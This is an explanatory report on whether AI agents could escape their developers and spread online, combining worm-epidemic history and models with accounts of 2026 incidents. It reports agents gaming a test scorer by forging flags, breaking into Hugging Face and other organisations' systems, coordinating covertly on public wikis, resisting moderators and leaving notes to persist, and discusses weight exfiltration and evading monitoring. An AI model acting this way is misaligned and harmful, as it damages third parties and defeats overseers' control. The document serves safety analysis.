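# Could an AI escape and spread over the internet, and how capable would it have to be?

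## What it means for an AI to escape and spread

An artificial intelligence (AI) system escapes when a working copy of it runs on computers that its developer or operator does not control. It spreads when that copy sets up further copies on other machines without human help. Whether this could happen depends partly on whether the internet has enough poorly defended machines, with enough computing power, for copies to multiply faster than people remove them. The other question is how capable the AI would have to be, and whether the danger stays low until a system is about as good as a skilled person at breaking into computers, running servers and avoiding removal.

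Security researchers had worked on parts of the problem for years, but the public took little notice until the summer of 2026. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that on July 16 Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that days later OpenAI revealed its own models were behind it. At the end of the month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had reached the live systems of three organisations during security tests. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described agents that had created fake profiles and attacked service providers, according to Fortune (2026). An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions on computers. In September, news broke that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a public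 wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers searching for more such sites say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14.

The most quoted warning came that same month from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that, unless companies devote more time to safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The scenario involved a botnet, a network of machines under one hidden controller, and the damage could run to billions of dollars (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). By the end of September, CBS News was raising the question with a general audience in *Could AI really take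 over the internet?* (2026). A security researcher told the Harvard Gazette that, a year earlier, some people had still dismissed work on containing AI models as a defence against science fiction (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026).

Several experts disliked the tone of the coverage. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American much the same about the Hugging Face attack: "Was this really running amok? No". They have a good case about motive, since the agents were working toward goals that people had set, but motive has little bearing on spread. A computer virus has no motives, and whether a copy of an AI can run on a stranger's machine depends on the file, the machine and the defences around it. Some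 experts raise a more relevant doubt, that a takeover is far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

### What a model is made of

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Each number is called a parameter, and together they are called the model's weights. Developers set these numbers through training, a long and expensive computation that adjusts them until the model's output is good. The finished file can be stored on a disk like any other, and anyone who has it can run the model without repeating the training.

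Running a trained model to get output from it is called inference. For a language model, inference only turns text into more text. To act on a computer, the model needs a harness, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how a simple harness, which it calls "scaffolding", works. The harness first sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action available. The model writes out its next action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The harness carries out that action on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, then adds the action and its result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck.

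In those tests, the models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ran on their developers' servers. The harness sent text to them over the network and received text in return. Even if such an agent had copied every file it could reach, it would not have had a copy of itself, because the model's weights were stored elsewhere. Many commercial agents work the same way today, so an agent could get loose on the internet while its model stayed on the developer's servers.

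Then there is hardware. A model draws on its weights for every piece of text it produces, so they have to sit in fast memory, usually the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A short rule gives the amount:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 54 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can save space by rounding the numbers more coarsely, which loses some accuracy. If they store each parameter in half a byte, or four binary digits, it can take only sixteen different values, and the same model needs 13.5 GB. A good gaming computer may have a graphics card that can hold 13.5 GB, while 54 GB requires professional equipment or several cards. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at half a byte each. These figures cover only the weights, and inference takes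 more memory for the text the model is working on.

Moving the file is often the easy part. Over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second, 54 GB takes 72 minutes and 13.5 GB takes 18. A person or program must then install the inference software, fit the model to the hardware, connect a harness and make the system restart after a reboot. Kinniment and colleagues tested agents on parts of this work. In one task, they gave an agent an account with a cloud company and asked it to get GPT-J, a small, freely available model, running on a rented server. The agent had to configure the server, install the supporting software and write some simple code. The researchers considered this considerably easier than surviving in the wild, where the agent would not be given a prepaid account.

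### Four events that share a name

Much of the reporting in 2026 used "escape" for any case in which an agent did something outside its test environment. A photo caption in the Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) said that experimental models "had escaped into the wider web", and the headline of Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter described internal models escaping from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researcher Oliver Sourbut thought this loose language would lead people to overreact in some ways and underreact in others. His *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside.

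Breaking in means getting into someone else's computer without permission. The intruder usually exploits a vulnerability, which is a flaw or careless setting that lets outsiders in, or tricks a person into giving access. An AI that breaks in would be doing what human criminals already do every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide cost of these break-ins at trillions of dollars a year, but still regards the problem as largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

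In a breakout, an agent acts outside its sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, but its weights stay where they were. The developer can therefore end a breakout by halting inference, provided that somebody notices it and knows whose agent it is. The owner may not be known at first. As Miner (2026) points out in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack without knowing whose system had carried it out, and OpenAI came forward only five days later.

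In a full escape, the developer loses that off switch, because the weights, harness and hardware are all somewhere it has no authority over. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described one version to Ortutay. An AI arranges to run on an outside cloud company's hardware, and either it pays for the service or the people paying don't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. That is true of the original developer, but the cloud company could unplug the machine if it found out. By then, the AI might have set up other copies elsewhere.

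Infiltration from inside is harder to picture because the AI doesn't have to leave its developer's computers. An AI that already writes code or manages servers for the developer gains control it should not have, and might then run copies of itself in the developer's data centre without the usual monitoring. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses a related term, "rogue deployment", and suggests sorting possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve one. The developer owns the machines and could in principle switch them off, but may not know that the copies exist.

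As of October 2026, Sourbut counted breaking in and breaking out as things that had already happened, and full escape and infiltration as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The Hugging Face attack, Sourbut's running example, combined a breakout with a break-in. Anthropic's three cases fit the scheme less neatly, because Claude broke into other organisations' systems but had hardly any containment to break out of. According to Miner, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misconfiguration.

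Amodei's botnet does not clearly fit any one of the four. Its agents might run on copied weights, in which case each copy would be a full escape. They might equally be harnesses that run on hacked machines and send requests to a developer's service through stolen accounts. That kind of network could do great damage, but it would stop working once the developer found and closed the accounts.

### Three starting points

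How much an AI would have to accomplish depends on where its weights are to begin with.

Escape is hardest for a closed model, whose weights stay on its developer's servers and which everyone else can use only through a service. Such a model would have to gain access to the stored weights, which an agent has no reason to touch in its ordinary work. It would then have to get the weights past people whose job is to prevent that, and for the largest models the file is probably hundreds of gigabytes. It would also need a machine elsewhere that could run it. Breaking out of a test sandbox achieves none of these things by itself, though it may bring an agent closer to the servers where they become possible.

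The developer of an open-weight model has already published its weights for anyone to download and run, so the model does not have to steal them. After publication, the developer cannot recall the copies. The remaining work is to find hardware for new copies, install them and keep them running. A closed model is in much the same position if its weights have leaked or been stolen, so people may do the hardest part of an AI's escape for it.

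Or a person may release an AI because they want it to spread. This person supplies the weights, the harness, the first machine and the goal, so whether the model is inclined to copy itself no longer matters much. Its training to refuse harmful requests may not matter either, because someone who holds the weights can train the model further. Kinniment and colleagues also separated ability from inclination in their tests. When an agent refused a task, the human overseers overrode the refusal to find out whether it could do the task. Misra's point that the agents of 2026 only did as they were trained does not reduce this risk, because a person who wants to spread an AI would want one that does exactly what it is told.

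The capability needed therefore depends on how the model gets out. A closed model that escapes unaided must first defeat a well-funded security team, while one that a human deliberately releases only has to keep itself running once it is out.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Self-replication, in which an AI sets up another working copy of itself without human help, is one step in a longer process. In July 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed calling the whole process autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues at METR define it by four abilities: making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turning money or other resources into more computing power; installing its weights and harness on new systems and improving itself; and recognising when a strategy is failing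 and adopting another. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these on its own.

METR deliberately left the ability of a model to take its own weights out of a developer's servers off the list, so that the threshold would still be useful for judging the danger once a model's weights had been leaked or stolen. ARA therefore measures what happens after an escape, however it came about. The worry behind it is scale. Kinniment and colleagues argue that it is much harder to estimate the harm that thousands or millions of copies might do over years than the harm from one supervised copy, because the copies could spend what they earn on growing in number or on training better successors, and even crude crimes such as blackmail would add up.

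*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) draws the boundary differently, treating self-replication as the essential step toward a fleet of uncontrolled agents. It also quotes a version of ARA from Anthropic that gives more weight to attack and includes exploiting security vulnerabilities and deceiving humans among the abilities to measure. The two versions suggest different ways for a population of copies to grow. The copies could earn money and rent computers, in which case they would look like ordinary customers to a cloud company. They could also hack into computers, which would avoid rent, but the owner of each machine might notice and remove them.

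METR's definition requires more than an AI would need in order to spread. An AI that ran entirely on hacked machines would not need to earn money, and it might fail METR's test while still infecting many computers. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without human input, were infecting many machines long before language models existed. Some collected ransom payments for the people who released them, but they could not devise new methods when their few built-in ones stopped working.

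## How self-copying programs spread across the internet

Robert T. Morris wrote and released the first worm to cause widespread havoc, a 99-line program, on the evening of November 2, 1988. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, recounts that six and a half hours later Andy Sudduth of Harvard University posted a warning that a virus might be loose on the internet. By then computers across the United States were grinding to a halt because copies of the program were using up all their resources. Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) says the worm reportedly reached 10% of the internet. The internet was then small enough for administrators to clear the worm within days by disconnecting machines and sending one another fixes.

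### From Code Red to WannaCry

Code Red spread on a much bigger network. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a patch to fix the flaw on June 26, 2001. The first version of the worm appeared on July 12 and spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried. On July 19 somebody released a version without the mistake. Moore, Shannon and claffy counted 359,104 machines infected in less than 14 hours, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute. The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to stop infecting machines on the 20th of each month. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but so many copies were active on July 19 that the worm infected some machines while their owners were installing the patch.

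Slammer infected fewer machines, but much faster. It started on January 25, 2003, among computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes, the worm's traffic filled so many connections that new copies had to compete with old ones for capacity, and this was mainly what slowed its spread. Even so, over 90% of the vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. The same team's fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), puts the total at 75,000 machines or more. Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks badly enough to cancel flights and put cash machines out of service. Within an hour many network operators were blocking that traffic, which eased the congestion but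 prevented almost no infections because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

The Conficker worm, first detected in November 2008, spread among ordinary Windows computers. Microsoft had just released a patch, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009 (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, 2015). Every day, infected machines checked 250 newly generated web addresses for instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, set out to register or block all of them before the worm's creators could use any. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking with more than 100 countries (Conficker Working Group, 2010). It mostly succeeded, and the creators lost control of their botnet, but about a year later the worm was still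 on well over 6 million machines, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*.

Totals like that are rough because researchers usually count internet addresses, and many providers regularly give the same machine a new one. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues found Code Red at two million addresses, but at no more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

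Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports 834 infected devices in the first minute and 64,500 within 20 hours. It estimates that infections initially doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than Code Red's. It suggests that the devices were too weak and poorly connected to spread Mirai faster, or that the servers its operators used to install it could not keep up. The botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices that September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

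In May 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that a patch had been available for months. A security researcher curbed the outbreak on its first day by luck. The worm looked up an unregistered web address before running and shut down if it got an answer, and the researcher had noticed the address and registered it.

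### The epidemic model

The speeds of these outbreaks differ enormously, but a simple equation describes the early growth of several of them. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, borrowed it from the study of disease. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm. Let b be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost all the others are clean. Later on, a share i of the vulnerable machines it finds will have the worm already, so each infected machine produces only b(1 − i) new infections per hour. Multiplying by the share of machines doing the infecting gives the rate of growth:

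di/dt = b i (1 − i)

While i is small, the term in brackets is close to one and the infection grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines have the worm. After that most attempts hit machines that are already infected, and the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Plotted against time, this gives a stretched S, with the formula

i = e^(b(t − T)) / (1 + e^(b(t − T)))

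where T is the time at which the worm reaches half the machines.

Staniford and his co-authors fitted this curve to records of the infection attempts that reached one organisation's network on July 19, 2001. They got a b of about 1.8 per hour for Code Red, which means the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes at first. If the worm started on one of 360,000 vulnerable machines, it would reach 10,000 machines after 5.1 hours, 180,000 after 7.1 hours and 350,000 after 9.1 hours. The first 10,000 infections take longer than the next 340,000, so anyone watching the early hours would see little cause for alarm.

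The real outbreak came close to this. Moore, Shannon and claffy saw the new version start at about 10:00 UTC, and Staniford's fitted curve reaches its halfway point just before 17:00. The agreement depends partly on the assumption of a single starting machine. The rate is also uncertain, since Moore and colleagues' Slammer study gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes.

So far the equation assumes that nobody cleans an infected machine. Let owners clean them at a rate g per hour, and suppose for now that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again. Then

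di/dt = b i (1 − i) − g i = i [b(1 − i) − g]

At the start i is almost zero, so the expression in square brackets is almost exactly b − g. The infection therefore grows if b is greater than g and dies out if b is smaller. A machine stays infected for 1/g hours on average and, at the start of an outbreak, infects b others per hour, so it infects b/g others before somebody cleans it. The worm spreads only if this number, called the reproduction number, is above one. A growing outbreak levels off when the expression in brackets reaches zero, at i = 1 − g/b.

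With a b of 1.8, owners would have had to clean each machine within an average of 33 minutes to stop Code Red from growing. For Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, they would have had about 12 seconds. No administrator works that fast, so the only safe machines were those that were already patched when Slammer appeared or that it could not reach.

### What sets the speed

The value of b depends on the network as well as on the program. Code Red and Slammer both picked addresses at random, and for a worm of that kind

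b = attempts per hour × share of addresses with a vulnerable machine

The formula fits the Slammer data fairly well. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second. Of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the range it searched, at least 75,000 led to a vulnerable machine. With these figures, the formula predicts a doubling about every ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5. Code Red had nearly five times as many vulnerable machines to find, but it spread more slowly because each copy made only about 11 attempts per second.

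Much of that difference came from size. Slammer was 404 bytes long, including the addressing information, and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. An infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies, so only its connection limited how fast it sent them. Code Red was about 4,000 bytes and had to wait for an answer from each address before continuing. The devices Mirai infected were slower still. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that most of them sent less than 250 bytes per second while searching for new victims, compared with 1.5 million for a machine infected with Slammer.

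The second factor in the formula, the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine, depends on how many computers have the same flaw. Code Red and Slammer each relied on one flaw in one company's software, and most of the Mirai devices that researchers could identify came from a few manufacturers. In late November 2016 an offshoot of Mirai began attacking a single flaw in home routers, and the total number of Mirai infections jumped to its peak of 600,000. The number fell after Deutsche Telekom, a German telephone company, patched its customers' routers.

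A worm can exploit a flaw only on machines it can reach. Conficker's original version could not infect a computer behind a firewall, a filter that blocks unwanted connections from outside. Firewalls are an imperfect defence because a worm can spread in more than one way. Nimda, which appeared two months after Code Red, also spread by email, which many firewalls let through. This allowed it to reach internal networks that had seemed safe.

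The worms also spread because owners were slow to install patches. Code Red's patch had been out for 23 days when the fast version of the worm appeared, and Slammer's had been out for about six months when that worm appeared. After Code Red's fast version spread, Moore, Shannon and claffy checked 10,000 of the infected addresses every day. In the last week of July, with the worm in the news and a second outbreak expected on August 1, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% once the second outbreak was under way. By August 14 it was about two-thirds in the United Kingdom and 13% in China. Infections rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home, so many of the machines seem to have been office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

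Staniford and colleagues had inferred a faster response from the growth rate, b. Their estimate of b for August 1 was 0.7, a little under 40% of the July figure, and they took the drop as a sign that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. The survey is better evidence because it checked the machines directly, so the slowdown probably had other causes as well.

### Why worms burn out, and why some persist

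Patching, unlike cleaning, stops a machine from catching the same worm again. If s is the share of the originally vulnerable machines that are still unpatched, new infections start at a rate of b × s instead of b, and the worm dies out once b × s falls below g. A worm that exploits a fixed list of flaws cannot raise s again. Guan and colleagues argue that this is why patching has so far been enough to interrupt worms, even those that could use several flaws. Such a worm can exploit new flaws only if a person writes an update, as the people behind Conficker and Mirai's offshoots did.

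The condition also shows how much patching it can take to eliminate a worm. If a machine with Code Red stayed infected for one day on average (an assumed figure), the reproduction number at the start would have been 1.8 × 24, or about 43. Owners would then have had to patch nearly 98% of vulnerable machines, far more than the 64% that the survey found. Code Red did come back every month for some time after the first outbreak.

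Conficker lasted much longer. Six years after the alliance cut it off from its creators, nearly a million machines still had it. Asghari and colleagues analysed its attempts to contact the blocked addresses from 62 countries and found that in the median country the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every eighteen months. Some countries had set up national centres to warn owners and help them clean up, but this made no visible difference to the rate. Owners seemed to clean infected machines even more slowly than they replaced old Windows XP computers, so many infections may have ended only when somebody threw the machine away. Some internet providers may also have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth calling customers about.

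Simple epidemic models describe these long tails badly. In *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (2016), Märtens, Asghari and colleagues examine Conficker and question several of the usual assumptions, including that infection and cleaning rates stay constant and that every machine can reach every other.

Mirai persisted by constantly reinfecting devices. In early 2018, Griffioen ran 7,500 decoy devices for six weeks and tracked individual infections using attacks on the decoys and traffic to unused addresses. On an average day, Mirai and its offshoots infected 27,182 devices and lost 26,757, usually because somebody restarted them. One of these programs typically reinfected a restarted device after about a day and a half. Overall, 88.5% of new infections were on previously infected devices.

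Griffioen calculated a reproduction number of 1.0033, barely enough for the infection to sustain itself. In any infection of stable size, each machine passes the worm on to about one other before somebody cleans it, however fast the worm could grow on a fresh network, so this figure doesn't measure how contagious Mirai was in 2016. A conference paper from the same project, *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, goes further and concludes that the botnets would have died out if their operators had not continually started new infections. The operators evidently kept doing so, since traffic from Mirai-based botnets was still the third most common type of attack in one category that the network company Cloudflare tracks in the first quarter of 2025, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

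### What an AI would change

An AI that could find flaws for itself would weaken the main defence against worms. It could attack any machine with a flaw it was able to find and use, rather than only the machines that share one particular flaw. Patching one flaw would protect only the machines that had no other flaw the AI could use, so s would fall much more slowly than it did for Code Red. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, have built an experimental worm of this kind and tested it on an isolated network. However, a model that has to study each machine will make far fewer attempts per hour than a program that repeats one fixed attack.

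The other difference, file size, works against the AI. Even in its 13.5 GB form, the 27-billion-parameter model described earlier is about 33 million times the size of Slammer. At 18 minutes a copy, an infected machine could send out at most three copies an hour. That is too slow for growth like Slammer's but still faster than Code Red's 1.8 an hour, so file size alone would not keep an AI from spreading quickly.

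Hardware is a tighter limit. Slammer could run on any machine with the flawed software, and Mirai ran on cameras. If every copy of an AI needed its own model, b would depend only on the vulnerable machines with a large enough graphics card. Weaker machines could still spread the infection by sending their requests to a stronger one, as they did in the Toronto experiment, but they would stop working as agents if they lost contact with every machine running the model.

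## How an AI could leave its developer's computers

Unlike the Code Red worm, an agent built on a closed model does not carry everything it needs to run on the next machine. It can therefore break out of its sandbox and into another company's network and still depend on its developer's servers.

In 2026, agents proved very good at getting from one system to another. That year's incidents provide much less evidence about the steps that would turn a breakout into an escape: reading the stored weights, sending them out and having a machine ready to receive them.

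### Moving the weights

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their parameter counts, so suppose that a model has 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. By the memory rule given earlier, its weights take up 5 trillion bytes, or 5 terabytes (TB). Network speeds are in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so the sender has to move 40 trillion bits:

transfer time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

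Sending the file at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes more than four and a half days. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve both times, but the agent would have to process the whole file first. Large data centres have much faster connections than these, so the receiving machine may well be the slowest part.

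The receiving machine needs several terabytes of free storage and has to stay reachable until the transfer finishes. The copy cannot run until the whole file has arrived, so a partial transfer is useless if the agent loses access and cannot get it back.

The size also makes the transfer easier to notice. Terabytes leaving a store that normally sends data only to the developer's own machines should stand out in any record of network traffic. A slower transfer stands out less but gives people more time to find it. Developers can also cap the rate at which data leaves the servers that hold the weights. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, the same file would take 463 days. Such a cap is practical for a research machine, which mostly sends out text, but a service with millions of users needs a much higher one.

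People can also guard the file directly. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). An AI that ran extra copies of itself inside the company, the infiltration that Sourbut describes, would avoid the transfer. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could already start small unauthorised deployments but were poor at hiding them.

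### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and the researchers meant each agent to work alone.

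They launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on July 7. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that the agents shared, and others found it and replied. Of the tasks that agents later discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

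OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, to study what followed. They counted roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released.

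Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, within hours of finding one another. But the agents had concluded that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, had instead described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

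The researchers used AI to sort the motives that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 cases and was the main motive in about 60, while finding solutions was the main motive in about 30. These figures are rough because the researchers had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the researchers found no sign that it had deceived them but could not rule it out.

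The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have submitted their forged answers on the first evening and received full marks.

On July 10, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts, which their owners had left exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents had broken into the company's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on dozens of machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several internal systems. According to The Record, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, which other people download and run on their own computers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the break-in was "the highest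 level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model in a cyber operation.

### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to agents with a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the shared service. OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of the service. It closed the route they had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents were back on the internet and had a new message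 board.

Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and locked the agents out on July 13. It announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, after an alert about activity on its own network. That was nine days after the break-in and twelve days after the agents regained internet access.

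OpenAI does not report that any model weights left the company. No outsider has confirmed that they stayed there, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine the extent of the security breach and their study ends on July 13. Between then and July 19, agents gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked machines that supported the sandboxes, and obtained keys to other systems. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, a reasonable precaution that does not suggest anyone had taken them.

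The way the attack ended is better evidence that the agents still depended on OpenAI's servers. Early on July 12 a large share of them, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked the rest out. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut down the first group. That would not have stopped copies running on other people's machines.

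The agents did show that they could move files. On July 12 one of them downloaded 731 megabytes of test material, which takes about a minute at 100 megabits per second. The 5 TB model would be about 6,800 times as large and would take less than five days to transfer at that speed. The agents had internet access for twelve days before OpenAI linked them to the attack, so the transfer time alone would not have protected the weights. Preventing the transfer would have required controls on who could read the weights, or somebody noticing the traffic.

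The agents also kept the work going without copying any weights. Agents whose budgets were running out left notes for agents with more time. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. A project can continue after the agents that began it have stopped, as long as the developer keeps starting new agents that can read the old notes.

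### Anthropic's tests and the public websites

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation, but the test machines had been misconfigured with internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the tests.

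Four of the runs involved one company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another test an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. That model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but three unplanned incidents with different tasks are very weak evidence.

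The remaining case is the most relevant to worms. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. One of them belonged to a security company Claude had not known existed, and Claude used login details it collected there to get further into the company's systems. The package contained code Claude had written, not a copy of Claude, and Anthropic mentions no attempt by the package to copy itself. Along the way, Claude tried several ways to get money for a phone number it wanted for opening an account, but all of them failed. Earning money is one of the abilities in METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation.

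Anthropic found no run in which Claude copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The test machines had no connection to the company's sensitive systems, so these agents were far from being able to reach their own weights. Even so, Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late July, though the earliest date from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

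The cases that emerged in September were less aggressive. The first involved DseWiki, a small German-language site for programmers. OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits there over three months and resisted a moderator's attempts to remove them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. The agents were taking a test of web research. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that their web access was supposed to be controlled, but they had found that they could edit public pages and used them to work together. OpenAI called it a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents had not behaved as people wanted. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had known about the case for weeks without disclosing it.

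Other investigators soon found more sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, identified 18 that agents had used between May and July. The Express Tribune (2026) describes the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, OpenAI said it had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. That is probably true, but outsiders found many of these sites before OpenAI mentioned them, so its own list of incidents is not a reliable count.

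### What internet access contributed

Claude mainly found targets on the internet. It was looking for fictional companies and found real ones. The agents on the wikis used the internet to leave messages.

The Hugging Face attack depended on internet access in more ways, because the access supplied much of the reason for the attack as well as the means. The agents found the login details online, along with the published description of ExploitGym. That description helped them forge the flags, but it also misled them into thinking the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. Without the description, some of the agents might have submitted their answers and finished.

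It also gave the agents places to work from. They took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and launched attacks from there. In total they used four accounts on four outside services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. They could also start new programs on Hugging Face's machines, which an escaping model would need to do. OpenAI describes these places as relays, storage and bases for attack, but does not say that any of them ran a copy of the model. A small server can serve as such a base but could not hold a leading model.

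Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and all the website cases. It might not have prevented the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, since an agent inside a company's network has other machines to attack.

### A warning, or a badly run test

Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately to look for answers. After the investigation, she called the incident a major warning, and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, a typical published case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. She wrote that the July incident felt like more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking control of the AI company itself. She also forecast that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden,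 lasting deployment inside such a company. That would be a considerable advance on METR's May finding, which concerned small deployments that investigators would probably discover.

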